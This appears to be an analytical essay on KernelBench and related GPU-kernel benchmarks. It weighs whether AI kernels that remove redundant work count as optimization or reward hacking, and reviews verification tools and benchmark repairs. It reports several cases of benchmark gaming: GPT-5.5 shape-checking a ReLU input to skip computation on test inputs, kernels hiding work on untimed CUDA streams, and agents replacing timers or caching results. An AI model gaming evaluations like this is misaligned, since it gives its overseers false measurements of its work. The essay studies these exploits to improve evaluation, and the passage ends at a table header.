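| Level 3, 35: recurrent network | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0 | Starts from zeros instead of random values |

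The hinge loss kernel is wrong because it matches targets to rows instead of columns. The loss is the average of max(0, 1 − prediction × target). Suppose the rows of predictions are (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the targets are 1 for the first column and −1 for the second. The correct average is (1 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.25, but the kernel returns (1 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75. The two results are almost equal in the benchmark because it averages over more than a billion random predictions. Rescaling the inputs or reversing their signs doesn't change that, because the predictions remain random and independent of the targets.

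The constant in the NetVLAD kernel is wrong if any of the 32 vectors is zero. With one zero vector, the true length is √31, and the kernel's output is about 1.6% too small. With eight, it is 13% too small. GPT-5.5 gave this as the reason for its verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also objected to the constant, but it claimed as well that the first normalization runs along the wrong dimension. The code printed by Zhang and colleagues contradicts that second claim. A reviewer therefore has to check a judge's reasons as well as its verdict. The kernel could keep the shortcut by counting the nonzero vectors, as long as none is so short that the normalization's small constant affects it.

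The cumulative product is a more doubtful case. The kernel fills the output with zeros, multiplies along each row, and stops when the running product underflows to exactly 0. This gives the correct output for finite inputs, because multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero. As GPT-5.5 pointed out, only a later infinity or NaN would change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Zhang and colleagues argue that the kernel would fail on inputs with larger values, but with such inputs the product would not reach zero, so the kernel would continue. For finite inputs, the benchmark's choice of numbers therefore affects only the speedup.

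In the recurrent network, the reference program draws a random starting state, so its output depends on that state as well as the input. After 512 time steps, the starting state has almost no effect on the result, and the change saves almost no time.

The eight kernels that only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged matter more for redundant programs. Zhang and colleagues describe them as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions whose outputs happen to stay within tolerance. A kernel that ignores the cropped edges in problem 44 would fit that description. Zhang and colleagues count a kernel as a hack only if both judges flag it, so they left these eight out. Including them would raise the count from four kernels (0.9%) to 12 (2.6%). Most of the 34 kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged differ from the reference program in how they treat NaN and other edge cases.

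Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues sometimes count all six flagged kernels as residual hacks and sometimes only four. They attribute the 453 kernels to five models, although they tested seven. Their published results imply 763 kernels faster than PyTorch for the seven models, and at least 505 for any five of them. Both totals exceed 453, so the audit apparently covered only part of the fast kernels, and its percentages may not apply to the rest.

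### The hardware speed limit

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculated that multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. This limit applies when the matrices can contain any numbers, so it doesn't apply to Level 1 problem 12, where one matrix is diagonal.

With N = M = 4,096, the reference program for problem 12 performs the same multiplication as the lab's example. With 16-bit numbers, a kernel that only scales the rows has to read one matrix of 33.6 megabytes and write another. At the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes

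67.1 megabytes ÷ 3.35 terabytes per second ≈ 0.020 milliseconds

so a correct kernel can run almost seven times as fast as the supposed limit.

The check is still useful if the reviewer calculates the limit from the simplified formula. For problem 12, a kernel time of 0.03 milliseconds is then plausible, while 0.005 is suspicious unless some of the data was still in the GPU's cache from the previous run. The lab calls its estimate very conservative because it assumes perfect use of the hardware and no time to start the kernel, so even a time close to the limit is worth checking. However, a time well above the limit does not show that a kernel is correct. The NetVLAD kernel, for example, was only 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch.

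KernelBench's evaluation code also has a cruder check, on by default, that flags any speedup above 10x. It would flag the fast kernels for problems 18, 42 and 44 whether or not their algebra is correct.

### What a formal proof can settle

Formal equivalence checking replaces test inputs with symbols. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents Volta, a tool that compares two kernels in PTX, NVIDIA's lowest-level documented GPU language. Like *Racer*, Volta writes each output as a formula, then subtracts one kernel's formula from the other's and checks whether the result is zero.

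For the cropped transposed convolution, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and filter (w₁, w₂, w₃), the shortcut minus the correct sum is

(x₁ + x₂)(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) − (x₁w₂ + x₂w₁ + x₁w₃ + x₂w₂) = x₁w₁ + x₂w₃

The difference is nonzero, and its remaining terms are exactly the products the kernel should have subtracted. The check uses no tolerance, so averaging over a large image can't hide the mistake.

Driscoll and colleagues prove that this method always gives the right answer for formulas made of sums, products and exponentials if the kernel's structure is simple enough. Volta verified an AI-written convolution kernel in about 46 seconds, and every kernel they tested took less than three minutes to check.

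Volta doesn't support square roots, which excludes GroupNorm and NetVLAD. It also rejects kernels that branch on the data, such as the cumulative product that stops at zero. It compares each block of GPU threads with the corresponding block in the other kernel, so it can't handle kernels that divide the work among blocks differently. A simplified kernel for problem 18 usually does this, because it replaces a series of PyTorch kernels with one. A reviewer could write a plain version of the reference program that fits in a single block, but the proof would cover only that small size and wouldn't show that the plain version matches PyTorch.

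*LARK* (2026) avoids that last gap by comparing kernels directly with their PyTorch reference programs. Language models write the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. With Claude Opus 5.5, *LARK* verified all five operator chains in a set of test tasks and nine of ten kernels from software that runs language models. It found a bug in the tenth kernel.

A proof also depends on which quantities are symbols and which are fixed numbers. The output of problem 23 simplifies to zero if a reviewer enters GroupNorm's scales as 1 and its shifts as 0, but not if the scales are symbols too.

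Volta and LARK use exact arithmetic. They can prove that m − m is 0, but that proof does not cover the case where m is infinite. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) uses floating-point arithmetic and applies its method to 30 KernelBench problems. The proofs must state their assumptions explicitly. For problem 80, a suitable assumption would be that the maximum m is finite, since m − m is then exactly 0 in floating point too.

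No such assumption would help for problem 18, because summing the weights first changes the rounding. The two programs are equal in exact arithmetic but not in floating point. A proof over the real numbers can confirm the algebra, but a reviewer still has to decide how large a rounding difference to accept.

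## Whether removing work counts as optimization

Proving a simplified kernel correct doesn't settle whether its speedup deserves credit. Researchers disagree even about the same simplification, such as scaling the rows in Level 1 problem 12 instead of multiplying by a diagonal matrix. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as an interesting algorithmic optimization. Li and colleagues use it in their introduction to show what CUDA-L1 can do. Lange and colleagues print an example of "cheating" that makes the same simplification.

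### Removing redundant work in compilers and by hand

The simplest argument for giving credit is that the kernel meets the benchmark's requirements. Its output is correct for every finite input, and it does run faster. Ouyang and colleagues let models decide which operations to optimize and how, and the standard prompt allows algorithmic changes. They even hope for such changes in Level 2, noting that a model may propose more complex algorithms than a compiler's rules allow.

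Removing redundant work is also an established branch of compiler research. Ding and Shen (2017), in *GLORE*, give the example of a loop that computes

d = Σᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢ w)

again and again, with a new w each time, until d is small. The sum equals Σᵢ aᵢ + w × Σᵢ bᵢ, so a program can compute the two sums once, and each round then takes one multiplication and one addition. With a million numbers and 100 rounds, this reduces 100 million multiplications to 100. The algebra is the same as in Level 2 problem 18, where a kernel sums the weights before multiplying. Ding and Shen built a tool that finds such redundancies automatically and tested it on 21 programs, some of which became faster by orders of magnitude.

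They also explain that many programs contain redundant work because programmers tend to implement formulas step by step, which makes the code easy to understand and maintain. The reference program for problem 12, `torch.diag(A) @ B`, is an example, since it looks just like the textbook formula. If such redundancy is common, removing it is an ordinary part of optimization.

Some of these simplifications took experts a lot of work to find. *Automatically Simplifying Reductions* (Job, 2024) describes a compiler that looks for sums whose parts a program can reuse. For example, computing the running totals of 1,000 numbers takes 499,500 additions if the program starts each total from scratch, but only 999 if it adds each number to the previous total. Job applied the compiler to a program that predicts how an RNA molecule folds. For a molecule with N building blocks, the slowest step of the original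 method takes time proportional to N⁴. In 1999, researchers found a way to do this step in time proportional to N³, which later teams painstakingly implemented. Job's compiler rediscovered this method automatically and found new ones. *Simplification of Polyhedral Reductions in Practice* (2024) reports four N³ versions for the same problem.

However, the RNA program has a purpose, and its output depends on its input. The comparison therefore supports giving credit for problems 12, 18 and 44 more strongly than for problem 80, which always returns zero. Compilers can also simplify problem 80's kind of code through constant folding, a standard technique that replaces an expression with its value if the compiler can work it out in advance. But if a compiler reduced an entire network layer to zeros, the programmer would probably suspect a bug.

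Li and colleagues' rules for CUDA-L1 also allow simplification. Their prompt requires exactly the same functionality as the reference program, and forbids caching results or changing settings such as the batch size. Scaling the rows in problem 12 follows these rules. Simplification also isn't on their list of reward hacks found during training. The most common hack was running work on extra CUDA streams, which are separate queues of GPU work that the timer didn't measure. At one point, 82 of 250 kernels did this.

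Still, problem 12 is not typical of what CUDA-L1 learned. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the ten most common optimization techniques from its kernels. None of the ten is an algebraic simplification; they all concern how the GPU carries out the work, such as the layout of data in memory, operator fusion and the arrangement of threads.

### Objections about generality, realism and skill

Lange and colleagues list "omitting redundant operations" among the exploits that language models find, along with overfitting to the test settings. They object that operations which look redundant "may be critical for generality". This objection applies to some kernels but not to simplification in general. Returning zeros for problem 23 is wrong once GroupNorm's scales differ, as they usually do after training. But scaling the rows in problem 12 is correct for any finite matrices, so the kernel loses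 no generality. The simplification in problem 13 is also general, because the program averages all channels into one before the softmax, however many channels there are.

Lange and colleagues are also inconsistent about what is at fault. They blame the reference program in problem 12 for not using broadcasting, but blame the kernel in problem 13 for hardcoding the result of the softmax. In both problems, the reference program does unnecessary work that the kernel leaves out.

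METR objects to uniform outputs on different grounds. It calls them "unrealistically easy to optimize", whereas it uses the word "cheating" for kernels that cache outputs. METR cares about realism because it wants to know how far AI can automate AI research and what that is worth. For example, it calculates that optimizing a KernelBench task with OpenAI's o3-mini pays for itself once the program has run for an average of 27 hours on an H100. A program that always returns zero would distort such an estimate, because a large speedup would count as a large saving even though nobody needs to run the program.

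This objection is weaker for wasteful formulas. METR points out that KernelBench's reference programs are naive PyTorch code, and considers them more representative of code from small research groups than of code for large-scale applications. If small groups do write code like `torch.diag(A) @ B`, removing the waste is useful to them.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang and colleagues are concerned with skill. They argue that counting the constant-output problems would credit models with kernel-writing skill for speedups that reflect "only specification analysis". By this they mean working out what the reference program computes. One way to separate the two skills is to write the simplified program in ordinary PyTorch and split the speedup into two factors:

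speedup = (time of reference ÷ time of simplified PyTorch) × (time of simplified PyTorch ÷ time of kernel)

The speedup is the product of two factors, one from simplifying the algebra and one from writing a good kernel. In problem 12, CUDA-L1's solution is one line of PyTorch, so its whole speedup of 64.4 comes from the algebra. The custom kernel by Lange and colleagues had a lower speedup, which suggests that its kernel factor was no more than about 1.

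The first factor also depends on the size of the tensors. Rajopadhye (2023), in *Maximal Simplification of Polyhedral Reductions*, notes that typical compiler optimizations speed up a program by a constant factor at best, whereas reducing complexity from cubic to quadratic gives a speedup that grows without limit with problem size. For two N × N matrices, the reference program in problem 12 takes N³ multiplications and the simplified one takes N². Doubling N should therefore roughly double the speedup, if the multiplication takes most of the reference program's time. The same line of code could produce a speedup of 64 or 128, depending on the tensor size the benchmark's developers chose.

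Still, analysing the program is part of writing kernels. Ouyang and colleagues expect a model to work out which operations would benefit most from optimization. They also say that the fastest kernels for whole network architectures need changes to the algorithm that compilers often can't make. Such kernels require skill in both analysis and kernel writing, whereas returning zeros for problem 80 requires almost no skill in kernel writing.

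### Constant outputs and input-dependent simplifications

Zhang and colleagues exclude problems 23, 80 and 83, which have constant outputs, but keep problems 18, 42 and 44, even though the best models reached speedups above 10 on them by simplifying. They keep these three because the outputs still depend on the input, so a kernel performs "real (if very small) computation".

This rule is easy to apply because anyone can test whether an output is constant by running the program on different inputs, without deciding how much removable work is too much. It also reflects a difference in what the kernel has to do. A kernel that returns zeros never reads its input. A kernel for problem 44 has to read every pixel (about 4.2 megabytes per image, with 64 channels of 128 × 128 pixels), add the pixels up efficiently in parallel and correct for the cropped edges. Some models will write this kernel better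 than others, but kernels that return zeros will all be about equally good.

However, the argument from skill also applies to problem 44. At the sizes in the earlier worked example, the simplification removes 99.95% of the arithmetic, compared with all of it in problem 80. A speedup above 10 on problem 44 therefore also comes mainly from analysing the specification.

A trivial change to a program can also affect whether it is excluded under the rule of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose the program in problem 80 added the first number of each input row to its result. The rest of the result would still be zero, so a kernel could skip the entire matrix multiplication and copy one number per row. But the output would now vary with the input, so the problem would stay in the benchmark.

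A strict limit on the share of removable work would exclude problem 12 along with problem 44, even though scaling the rows of a matrix is an ordinary operation that real programs need. In problem 12, which uses 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, scaling the rows removes 99.98% of the multiplications.

The instructions that Zhang and colleagues gave their two model judges don't settle the matter either, since they allow algebraic simplifications but also require the judges to check whether the kernel performs every operation. They list "skipping required operations" as a speed hack but don't explain which operations are required. This ambiguity affects the cumulative product kernel, which both judges flagged. On the test inputs, the product reaches zero within about 150 of 32,768 numbers, so the kernel skips more than 99% of the multiplications. It therefore fails a check that every operation is performed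 but passes a test of equivalence for finite inputs.

### A shortcut that depends on the test values

Level 1 problem 19 applies ReLU to a tensor of 4,096 × 393,216 numbers. The test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has exactly this shape and, if so, returns it unchanged. Its speedup of 374 was the highest that Zhang and colleagues observed on any problem. When they reversed the signs of the inputs, the correct output was zero everywhere, and the kernel returned negative numbers, with errors of up to 1.

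No correct kernel could be nearly as fast. A correct kernel would have to read 1.6 billion numbers and write as many, which is 12.9 gigabytes at four bytes per number. On the H200, this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch's ReLU already makes only a single pass over the data, so a correct kernel has little room to improve on it.

Deleting ReLU doesn't change the output for any test input, but this doesn't make the operation redundant, because the benchmark specifies the shape of the inputs and only samples their values. Ouyang and colleagues do write that the function get_inputs() specifies "the exact input tensors that the kernel needs to handle". But they introduce the function by explaining that the best kernel depends on the tensors' size and data type, and they describe the tests as random inputs of a prescribed shape and precision.

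Whether two programs are equivalent depends on which inputs they must handle, and this disagreement is about which inputs those are. Zhang and colleagues defend kernels that work only for the given shapes. In Level 2 problem 92, for example, GPT-5.5 used a loop over exactly 64 channels. Because the number is known in advance, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel had a speedup of 2.2. Zhang and colleagues see no such justification for relying on positive values, because a kernel that does so gives wrong results for other valid inputs.

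The shape check is also evidence of how the shortcut came about. A tensor's shape doesn't determine the signs of its values, and only get_inputs() connects this shape with positive ones, so the check differs from the fast paths that many legitimate kernels have for known shapes. For all other shapes, GPT-5.5's code runs a correct ReLU kernel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hack was deliberate. Code alone can't prove intent, but the model evidently could write a correct kernel and used it only for shapes that the test doesn't use.

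The reference program and its settings make problem 80's output zero, so a model could find the simplification without knowing the test values or seeing get_inputs().

### Correctness, usefulness and measurement

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the kernel is correct for all valid inputs, whether the program's owner would want it, and whether the speedup measures what people say it measures. The table gives the answers for four kernels, assuming the speedup is meant to measure kernel-writing skill.

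| Kernel | Is it correct? | Would the owner want it? | Does the speedup measure kernel-writing skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 problem 80: return zeros | Yes, for finite values | Only if the program is really meant to return zeros | No |
| Level 2 problem 44: multiply input sums by filter sums | Yes, with a correction for the cropped edges | Yes, if the program is meant to average over all pixels | Only to a small extent |
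| Level 1 problem 12: scale the rows | Yes, for finite values | Yes | Only to a small extent |
| Level 1 problem 19: return the input of ReLU unchanged | No, it is wrong for negative values | No | No |

A program like problem 80 almost certainly contains a mistake, because a layer that returns only zeros contributes nothing to a network. A good engineer would point this out before making the program faster. KernelBench scores only the output and the running time, so it can't reward doing so. The most helpful thing a model can do within the rules is to return the zeros and explain why in a comment.

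The owner of the program in problem 44 might be surprised that the positions of most pixels don't affect the output. That could be a reason to redesign the program, but the faster version is still useful if the averaging is intentional. Problem 12 is the clearest case of optimization, because the owner gets the same result much sooner and there is no sign of a mistake in the program's purpose.

Whether removing work counts as optimization depends on what a speedup is claimed to show. Ouyang and colleagues say that success on KernelBench "directly maps to production value". Problem 12 fits that claim because the same change would help anyone who runs such code, but problem 80 does not because its output is useless. If the claim is that a model can find a faster equivalent of a given program, the simplifications of problems 80, 44 and 12 are all successes. If the claim is about kernel-writing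 skill, only the speedup that remains after accounting for the algebraic simplification should count.

A kernel can therefore deserve full credit for correctness even when its speedup is poor evidence of skill. Li and colleagues have a good case that scaling the rows is a valid optimization, as do Zhang and colleagues that returning zeros shouldn't raise a model's average. These positions are compatible, but Lange and colleagues' claim that the kernel for problem 12 is cheating and its speedup "fake" conflicts with the evidence. The program really does run that much faster, and it still produces the required output.

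### Whether "reward hacking" is the right term

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that models often find ways to earn the reward on a technicality while "bypassing the real goal". Returning zeros for problem 80 fits this description if the goal is to write fast kernels for useful computations. It also fits in training, because a high reward for returning zeros teaches a model to look for computation it can avoid, whoever is to blame for the problem.

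The difference between removing redundant work and exploiting a timing loophole has to lie in what the kernel does, because the benchmark's developers made a mistake in both cases. They wrote a timer that misses work on extra CUDA streams, and almost everyone would call the use of that loophole reward hacking.

The timing loophole produces a false running time. Most of the exploits Lin and colleagues found while building SOL-ExecBench also falsify a result. Of the submissions in their trial, 134 replaced timing functions, 100 hid work on streams that the timer didn't record, and 67 stored correct results during the correctness check and returned them during timing. Together with less common exploits and the use of lower precision, these made up 14.5% of all submissions. Lin and colleagues rejected such submissions, but when an agent exploited an ambiguity in a problem's definition, they dropped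 the problem.

A kernel that returns zeros for problem 80 does what KernelBench asks, which is to produce the same output as the reference program in less time. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), which tests generated kernels inside real AI frameworks, defines reward hacking as exploiting loopholes in the evaluation "without genuinely solving the underlying task". This kernel does not fit that definition because it solves the task. It would also meet the conditions of *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, which gives credit for speed if the output is valid and the measured time is that of the submitted kernel.

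The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's own list of common reward hacks doesn't mention simplification either. It does include calling PyTorch operations instead of writing CUDA code, so CUDA-L1's one-line solution to problem 12 would count as a hack, but because the model didn't write a kernel, not because it skipped the zeros. The lab criticizes the problems, not the answers, when it describes chains of operations that cancel out as "uninformative for evaluating kernel quality".

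One way to judge a kernel is by what the model should have done instead. In the ReLU problem, it should have applied ReLU, so "reward hacking" is a good description of that kernel. In problem 80, the model was told to make the program fast, and the alternative was to multiply a large matrix and throw the result away, which no competent engineer would do. "Flawed problem" is more accurate there than "reward hacking".

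The choice of term matters because people may treat the number of reward hacks as evidence of how far they can trust a model. The ReLU kernel is a reason to trust GPT-5.5 less, since it returns wrong results to get a higher score. Returning zeros for problem 80 is no reason to trust a model less, and counting it as a reward hack too would make models that are better at algebra look less trustworthy.

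## Repairing, excluding or keeping the affected problems

If the fault lies in the problem and not in the kernel, the benchmark's developers can rewrite or replace the reference program. Users can exclude the problem, or keep it and report its speedup differently. KernelBench's developers and users have tried most of these options since 2025, and have sometimes treated the same problem in different ways.

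### What KernelBench v0.1 changed

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab announced v0.1, its revision of KernelBench, in an undated post that must be from 2025. The lab writes in the post that METR had re-evaluated KernelBench "earlier this year", and METR published its audit in February 2025. Zhang and colleagues cite the post as a 2026 publication.

The lab replaced a program only if it saw no way to fix it. It mentions two such cases in Level 1, a product over one dimension and a cosine-similarity loss. It kept programs with heavy reductions or redundant operations if those features reflect normal use or test an interesting edge case. Image classifiers, for example, often average each channel down to a single number before the last layer. The lab rewrote the other flawed programs.

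In Level 2, it fixed chains of operations that cancelled out. Some normalized the same values twice. If a row already has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the second normalization subtracts 0 and divides by 1. Others enlarged an image with a transposed convolution of stride 2 and then shrank it again by pooling. For the one-dimensional input (1, 2) and the filter (3, 5), the transposed convolution gives (3, 5, 6, 10), and averaging neighbouring pairs gives (4, 8), which is 4 times the input.

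The lab also fixed a softmax that came after a global mean, as in the original problem 13. Swapping the two steps would still have left the output constant, because a softmax across 16 channels returns 16 numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/16. A working repair could average over depth instead, so that the softmax still has 16 channels to normalize.

After these changes, the lab expected every problem to "produce outputs that vary across inputs". Problems 23, 80 and 83 still returned only zeros when Zhang and colleagues tested the suite in 2026. They evidently used the revised suite, because their ReLU problem has 1.6 billion numbers, too many to process in the 0.013 milliseconds that ReLU took in the original version. Neither they nor the lab explains why the three problems remained. The lab more likely overlooked them than chose to keep them, because a program that returns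 only zeros fails its own requirement. Some steps that do nothing also remained, such as taking the same mean a second time in problem 44.

Another change in v0.1 made such oversights distort speedup scores more. Many Level 1 and 2 programs had finished within microseconds, so most of their measured time went to starting a kernel. The lab resized the tensors, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds per program on an H100. This is sensible for ordinary problems, but a kernel that only returns a constant takes hardly any longer when the reference program gets slower. A kernel that writes its zeros in 0.01 milliseconds would score between 100 and 1,500 against programs in that range.

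Problem 80 probably came to distort scores more in this way. The original program, as Sakana AI shows it, multiplies a 128 × 512 matrix by a 512 × 1,024 matrix. This takes 67 million multiplications, which an H100 can do in microseconds. In the 2026 tests, the reference program took 0.386 milliseconds, and GPT-5.5's program, which returned zeros, scored 34.

### A worked repair of problem 80

The following repair is an illustration, not a change that the developers have made. The original chain is

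matrix multiplication → maximum of each row → subtract the mean → GELU

and the repaired chain swaps the two middle steps:

matrix multiplication → subtract the mean of each row → maximum of each row → GELU

In the code, this means moving the line `x = x - x.mean(dim=1, keepdim=True)` up by one. Suppose the multiplication returns three numbers for each of two samples:

| Step | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
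| Matrix multiplication | (1, 2, 6) | (2, 4, 6) |
| Original: maximum | 6 | 6 |
| Original: subtract the mean of that one number | 0 | 0 |
| Original: GELU | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired: subtract the row's mean (3 and 4) | (−2, −1, 3) | (−2, 0, 2) |
| Repaired: maximum | 3 | 2 |
| Repaired: GELU | 2.996 | 1.954 |

The original program returns 0 for both rows, while the repaired one returns two different numbers, even though both rows have the same maximum.

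A good repair must also make the expensive step necessary. Subtracting the same number from every value in a row lowers the maximum by that number, so

max(z − mean(z)) = max(z) − mean(z)

A kernel can therefore skip writing out the centred row, which is a small, legitimate optimization. It can also compute the mean from summed weights, as in problem 18. But the maximum depends on every number in the row, and no similar identity gives it without the matrix multiplication.

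The output also has to vary by more than the error margin. With the original sizes, PyTorch's default weights and normally distributed inputs, each row has 1,024 values with a standard deviation of about 0.58. The largest value is typically about 1.9 above the mean and varies by about 0.2 between samples. KernelBench's original margin for values of that size is about 0.03, so a kernel that always returned the typical value would fail.

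An even smaller repair to the program that Sakana AI shows would be to change the setting `max_dim` from 1 to 0. The program would then take the maximum over the 128 samples instead of the 1,024 features. Because the code fixes the dimension of the mean, the program would subtract the mean of 1,024 different maxima, and the result would vary. However, this would mix the samples in a batch, which a network would rarely need to do, so swapping the steps is the better repair.

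Swapping the operations does not help in problem 83, where the minimum with 0 and the clamp to the range from 0 to 1 give 0 in either order. One of the limits has to change. If the clamp ran from −1 to 1, negative values down to −1 would pass through unchanged, and the convolution before it would no longer be redundant. The minimum and the clamp would still be equivalent to a single clamp from −1 to 0, but this redundancy is acceptable because the extra step takes little compute.

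### Outputs that vary too little

Problem 23 is harder to repair. It averages the output of GroupNorm, and the normalized values add up to zero. Inserting a ReLU before the averaging step stops them from cancelling. For example, if the differences from the mean are −2, −1 and 3, ReLU turns them into 0, 0 and 3, which add up to 3.

But the program averages so many values that random differences between inputs almost disappear. If the normalized values follow a bell curve, their average after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, for nearly any random input. A kernel that always returned 0.40 might well pass the test, even though the output would depend on the input in exact arithmetic. Leaving out the final mean would be a better repair.

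*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tests for this defect directly. The benchmark, built at ETH Zurich, has 722 kernels, 233 of them derived from KernelBench. An answer that ignores its input had passed on 18 of the tasks adopted from other benchmarks. *HPCAgent-Bench* also reports that such an answer still passes the *KernelBench-Verified* check on 14 KernelBench problems. Even if these include problems 23, 80 and 83, at least 11 others have outputs that vary too little for the check to reject such an answer.

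Zhang and colleagues counted 3 problems whose programs are constant by algebra. Budanaz and colleagues counted 14 because they looked for any program on which a constant answer passes, whether or not the algebra justifies it. A benchmark needs both tests because the repairs differ. A program that is constant by algebra must be replaced, while one whose output varies too little may only need different inputs, different weights or a stricter tolerance.

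Budanaz and colleagues repaired the inputs of 201 adopted kernels, 182 of which come from two compiler test suites. Their benchmark draws input values from several distributions and varies input sizes. For 32-bit numbers, its absolute tolerance starts at 0.00001, a hundredth of the tolerance in *KernelBench-Verified*, and rises for long sums. An automatic test now checks whether each new kernel's output depends on its input.

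METR had repaired some problems in a similar way in 2025, by varying the model's weights or the spread of the inputs. It expected that better weights or inputs could also repair many of the 45 problems it removed. This would work for relu(x − 2), which needs only some inputs above 2, but m − mean(m) is always zero when m is a single finite number, whatever the inputs or weights.

### Excluding problems or kernels

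Excluding the affected problems takes the least work. Zhang and colleagues excluded problems 23, 80 and 83 and calculated their Level 2 results from the other 97, so they didn't have to write new programs or generate new kernels. Anyone who has the speedups for each problem in an older result can also drop the same three and recompute the average.

Researchers have not agreed on which problems to exclude. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) evaluate NVIDIA's kernel-writing agents on 59 KernelBench problems. They left out problem 80 because models frequently returned zeros for it, and problem 24 of Level 2 because its specification allows an unintended shortcut, which they don't describe. Problem 24 is not among the 88 problems that Lange and colleagues flagged or the three that Zhang and colleagues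 excluded.

Excluding a problem because models exploited it also makes the benchmark depend on which models were tested. A later model may exploit a problem that had looked sound. Redundancy in the reference program is a more stable criterion because it doesn't depend on whether any model has exploited it.

Hari and colleagues therefore also check individual kernels. They estimate the least time the GPU would need for the reference program's work, and reject any kernel that runs more than 10% faster than that. A language model also reads each kernel alongside a description of the expected work, and labels the kernel as free of issues, having minor issues or gaming the benchmark. A separate check rejects kernels that only call PyTorch operations. Without these filters, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high, although that figure covers all rejected kernels, not just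 simplifications.

The team applied similar rules to the roughly 30,000 kernels in Sakana AI's archive. When a problem's fastest kernel failed, the team tried the next fastest, and so on until one passed. This keeps the problem in the benchmark and bases its score on the fastest kernel that does the expected work.

These filters can also reject valid optimizations. CUDA-L1's one-line solution to the diagonal matrix problem would be rejected both because it uses only PyTorch and because it runs faster than a minimum time that counts the multiplications by zero. Filtering kernels also requires reviewing every submission, whereas the reference program has to be repaired only once.

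### Programs from real workloads

Replacement programs can come from networks that people use. METR added 14 problems: five based on DeepSeek-V3, three on a video generator, three on state space models, two on Llama, and one on Stable Diffusion 3. These problems are much harder than the random chains, and their solutions average about 500 lines. METR scaled the networks down to fit on one GPU. It describes the starting code as somewhat naive and doesn't mention checking the new programs for redundant steps.

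Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, after finding so many flawed KernelBench problems. Its tasks include training a small image classifier and running ResNet-18 and a Llama model. Each task can have several input configurations and sets of initial weights. Many tasks cover the backward pass used in training as well as the forward pass.

Testing several configurations helps if a simplification depends on one of them. A kernel that returns zeros for problem 23 would fail once GroupNorm's scales differed, and one that returns zeros for problem 80 would fail with `max_dim = 0`. But testing more configurations doesn't help if the simplification holds in all of them, as it does for multiplication by a diagonal matrix. For those cases, robust-kbench has to rely on its choice of realistic tasks.

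Hari and colleagues selected their 59 problems by measuring which operations take the most time in models such as Mistral-7B and Mamba. They also excluded pooling tasks, which should remove several chains that average a result down to almost nothing. Keeping the existing reference programs takes less work than writing new ones, but any flaws in the selected problems remain.

Programs from real networks contain fewer pointless steps than random chains of operations, because somebody included each step for a reason, but they can still contain avoidable work. For example, the second normalization in NetVLAD usually amounts to dividing by √32.

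Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed *D2K-BENCH* to test the removal of avoidable work. They chose 26 tasks for which experts had found a way to reduce computation or memory traffic. The tasks come from software such as vLLM and SGLang, which run language models, and the attention library FlashAttention.

One task comes from the optimizer Muon, which adjusts a network's weights during training. The reference program updates a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix X five times. Each update first multiplies X by its own transpose, which gives a smaller square matrix R, and then multiplies a polynomial in R by X:

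new X = (aI + bR + cR²) X, with R = X Xᵀ

This takes two large rectangular products per update, or ten in total. The expert version combines several polynomials into one square matrix before applying it to X. It does this in two segments, with a restart in between to limit rounding errors. Each segment needs one rectangular product to form R and another to update X, so the total falls from ten to four. The expert version multiplies more of the smaller square matrices, but these are symmetric, so it computes only about half of each.

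The output depends on the input, the operation has a clear purpose, and the simplification takes mathematical insight. In a benchmark of this kind, avoidable work in the reference program is not a flaw, as long as readers know that the speedup includes the gain from finding a better algorithm.

### Simplifying the reference or splitting the score

A benchmark could also simplify the reference program before timing it. In the diagonal matrix problem, the baseline would be `B * A.unsqueeze(1)` instead of `torch.diag(A) @ B`. CUDA-L1's speedup on that problem would fall from 64.4 to about 1, and a kernel would have to scale rows faster than the baseline to score higher. METR, Zhang and colleagues, and Hari and colleagues time the reference program as written.

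If the auditor simplifies the reference program but misses a shorter form, a model that finds it still gets a large speedup. A simplified reference also penalizes models that don't simplify. A kernel that performs the full multiplication as fast as PyTorch would score 1/64.4, or about 0.016, instead of 1. In a geometric mean over 100 problems, this one result would lower the average by 4%.

Giving the model the simplified program as its starting point would avoid that penalty, but the benchmark would no longer test whether the model can find the simplification. For problem 80, the simplified program only fills a tensor with zeros, so there would be nothing worth measuring.

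Reporting the speedup from algebra separately from the speedup from the kernel preserves more information. The KernelBench papers don't make this split. Zhang and colleagues partly do this for the three constant-output problems by leaving those speedups out of the average and listing them in an appendix.

D2K-BENCH comes closest to a general separation. Each model attempts every task twice, once without help and once with an expert's written explanation of the better design, which contains no source code or tuning parameters. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, solved every task both with and without the explanation. Their geometric mean speedup was 1.69 without it and 2.49 with it. The difference shows that these models could build faster kernels than they designed unaided, but it doesn't measure algebraic insight alone, because the explanation also covers data movement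 and low-level techniques.

A language model also scores the designs that the models propose on their own. It scores the code they write separately, without access to the running times. A KernelBench user could make a simpler version of the same comparison by running each affected problem twice, once with the original program and once with the simplified one.

### What the changes do to comparisons

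Every response changes the set of problems behind the average:

| Problem set | Problems from Levels 1 to 3 | Treatment of redundant programs |
|---|---|---|
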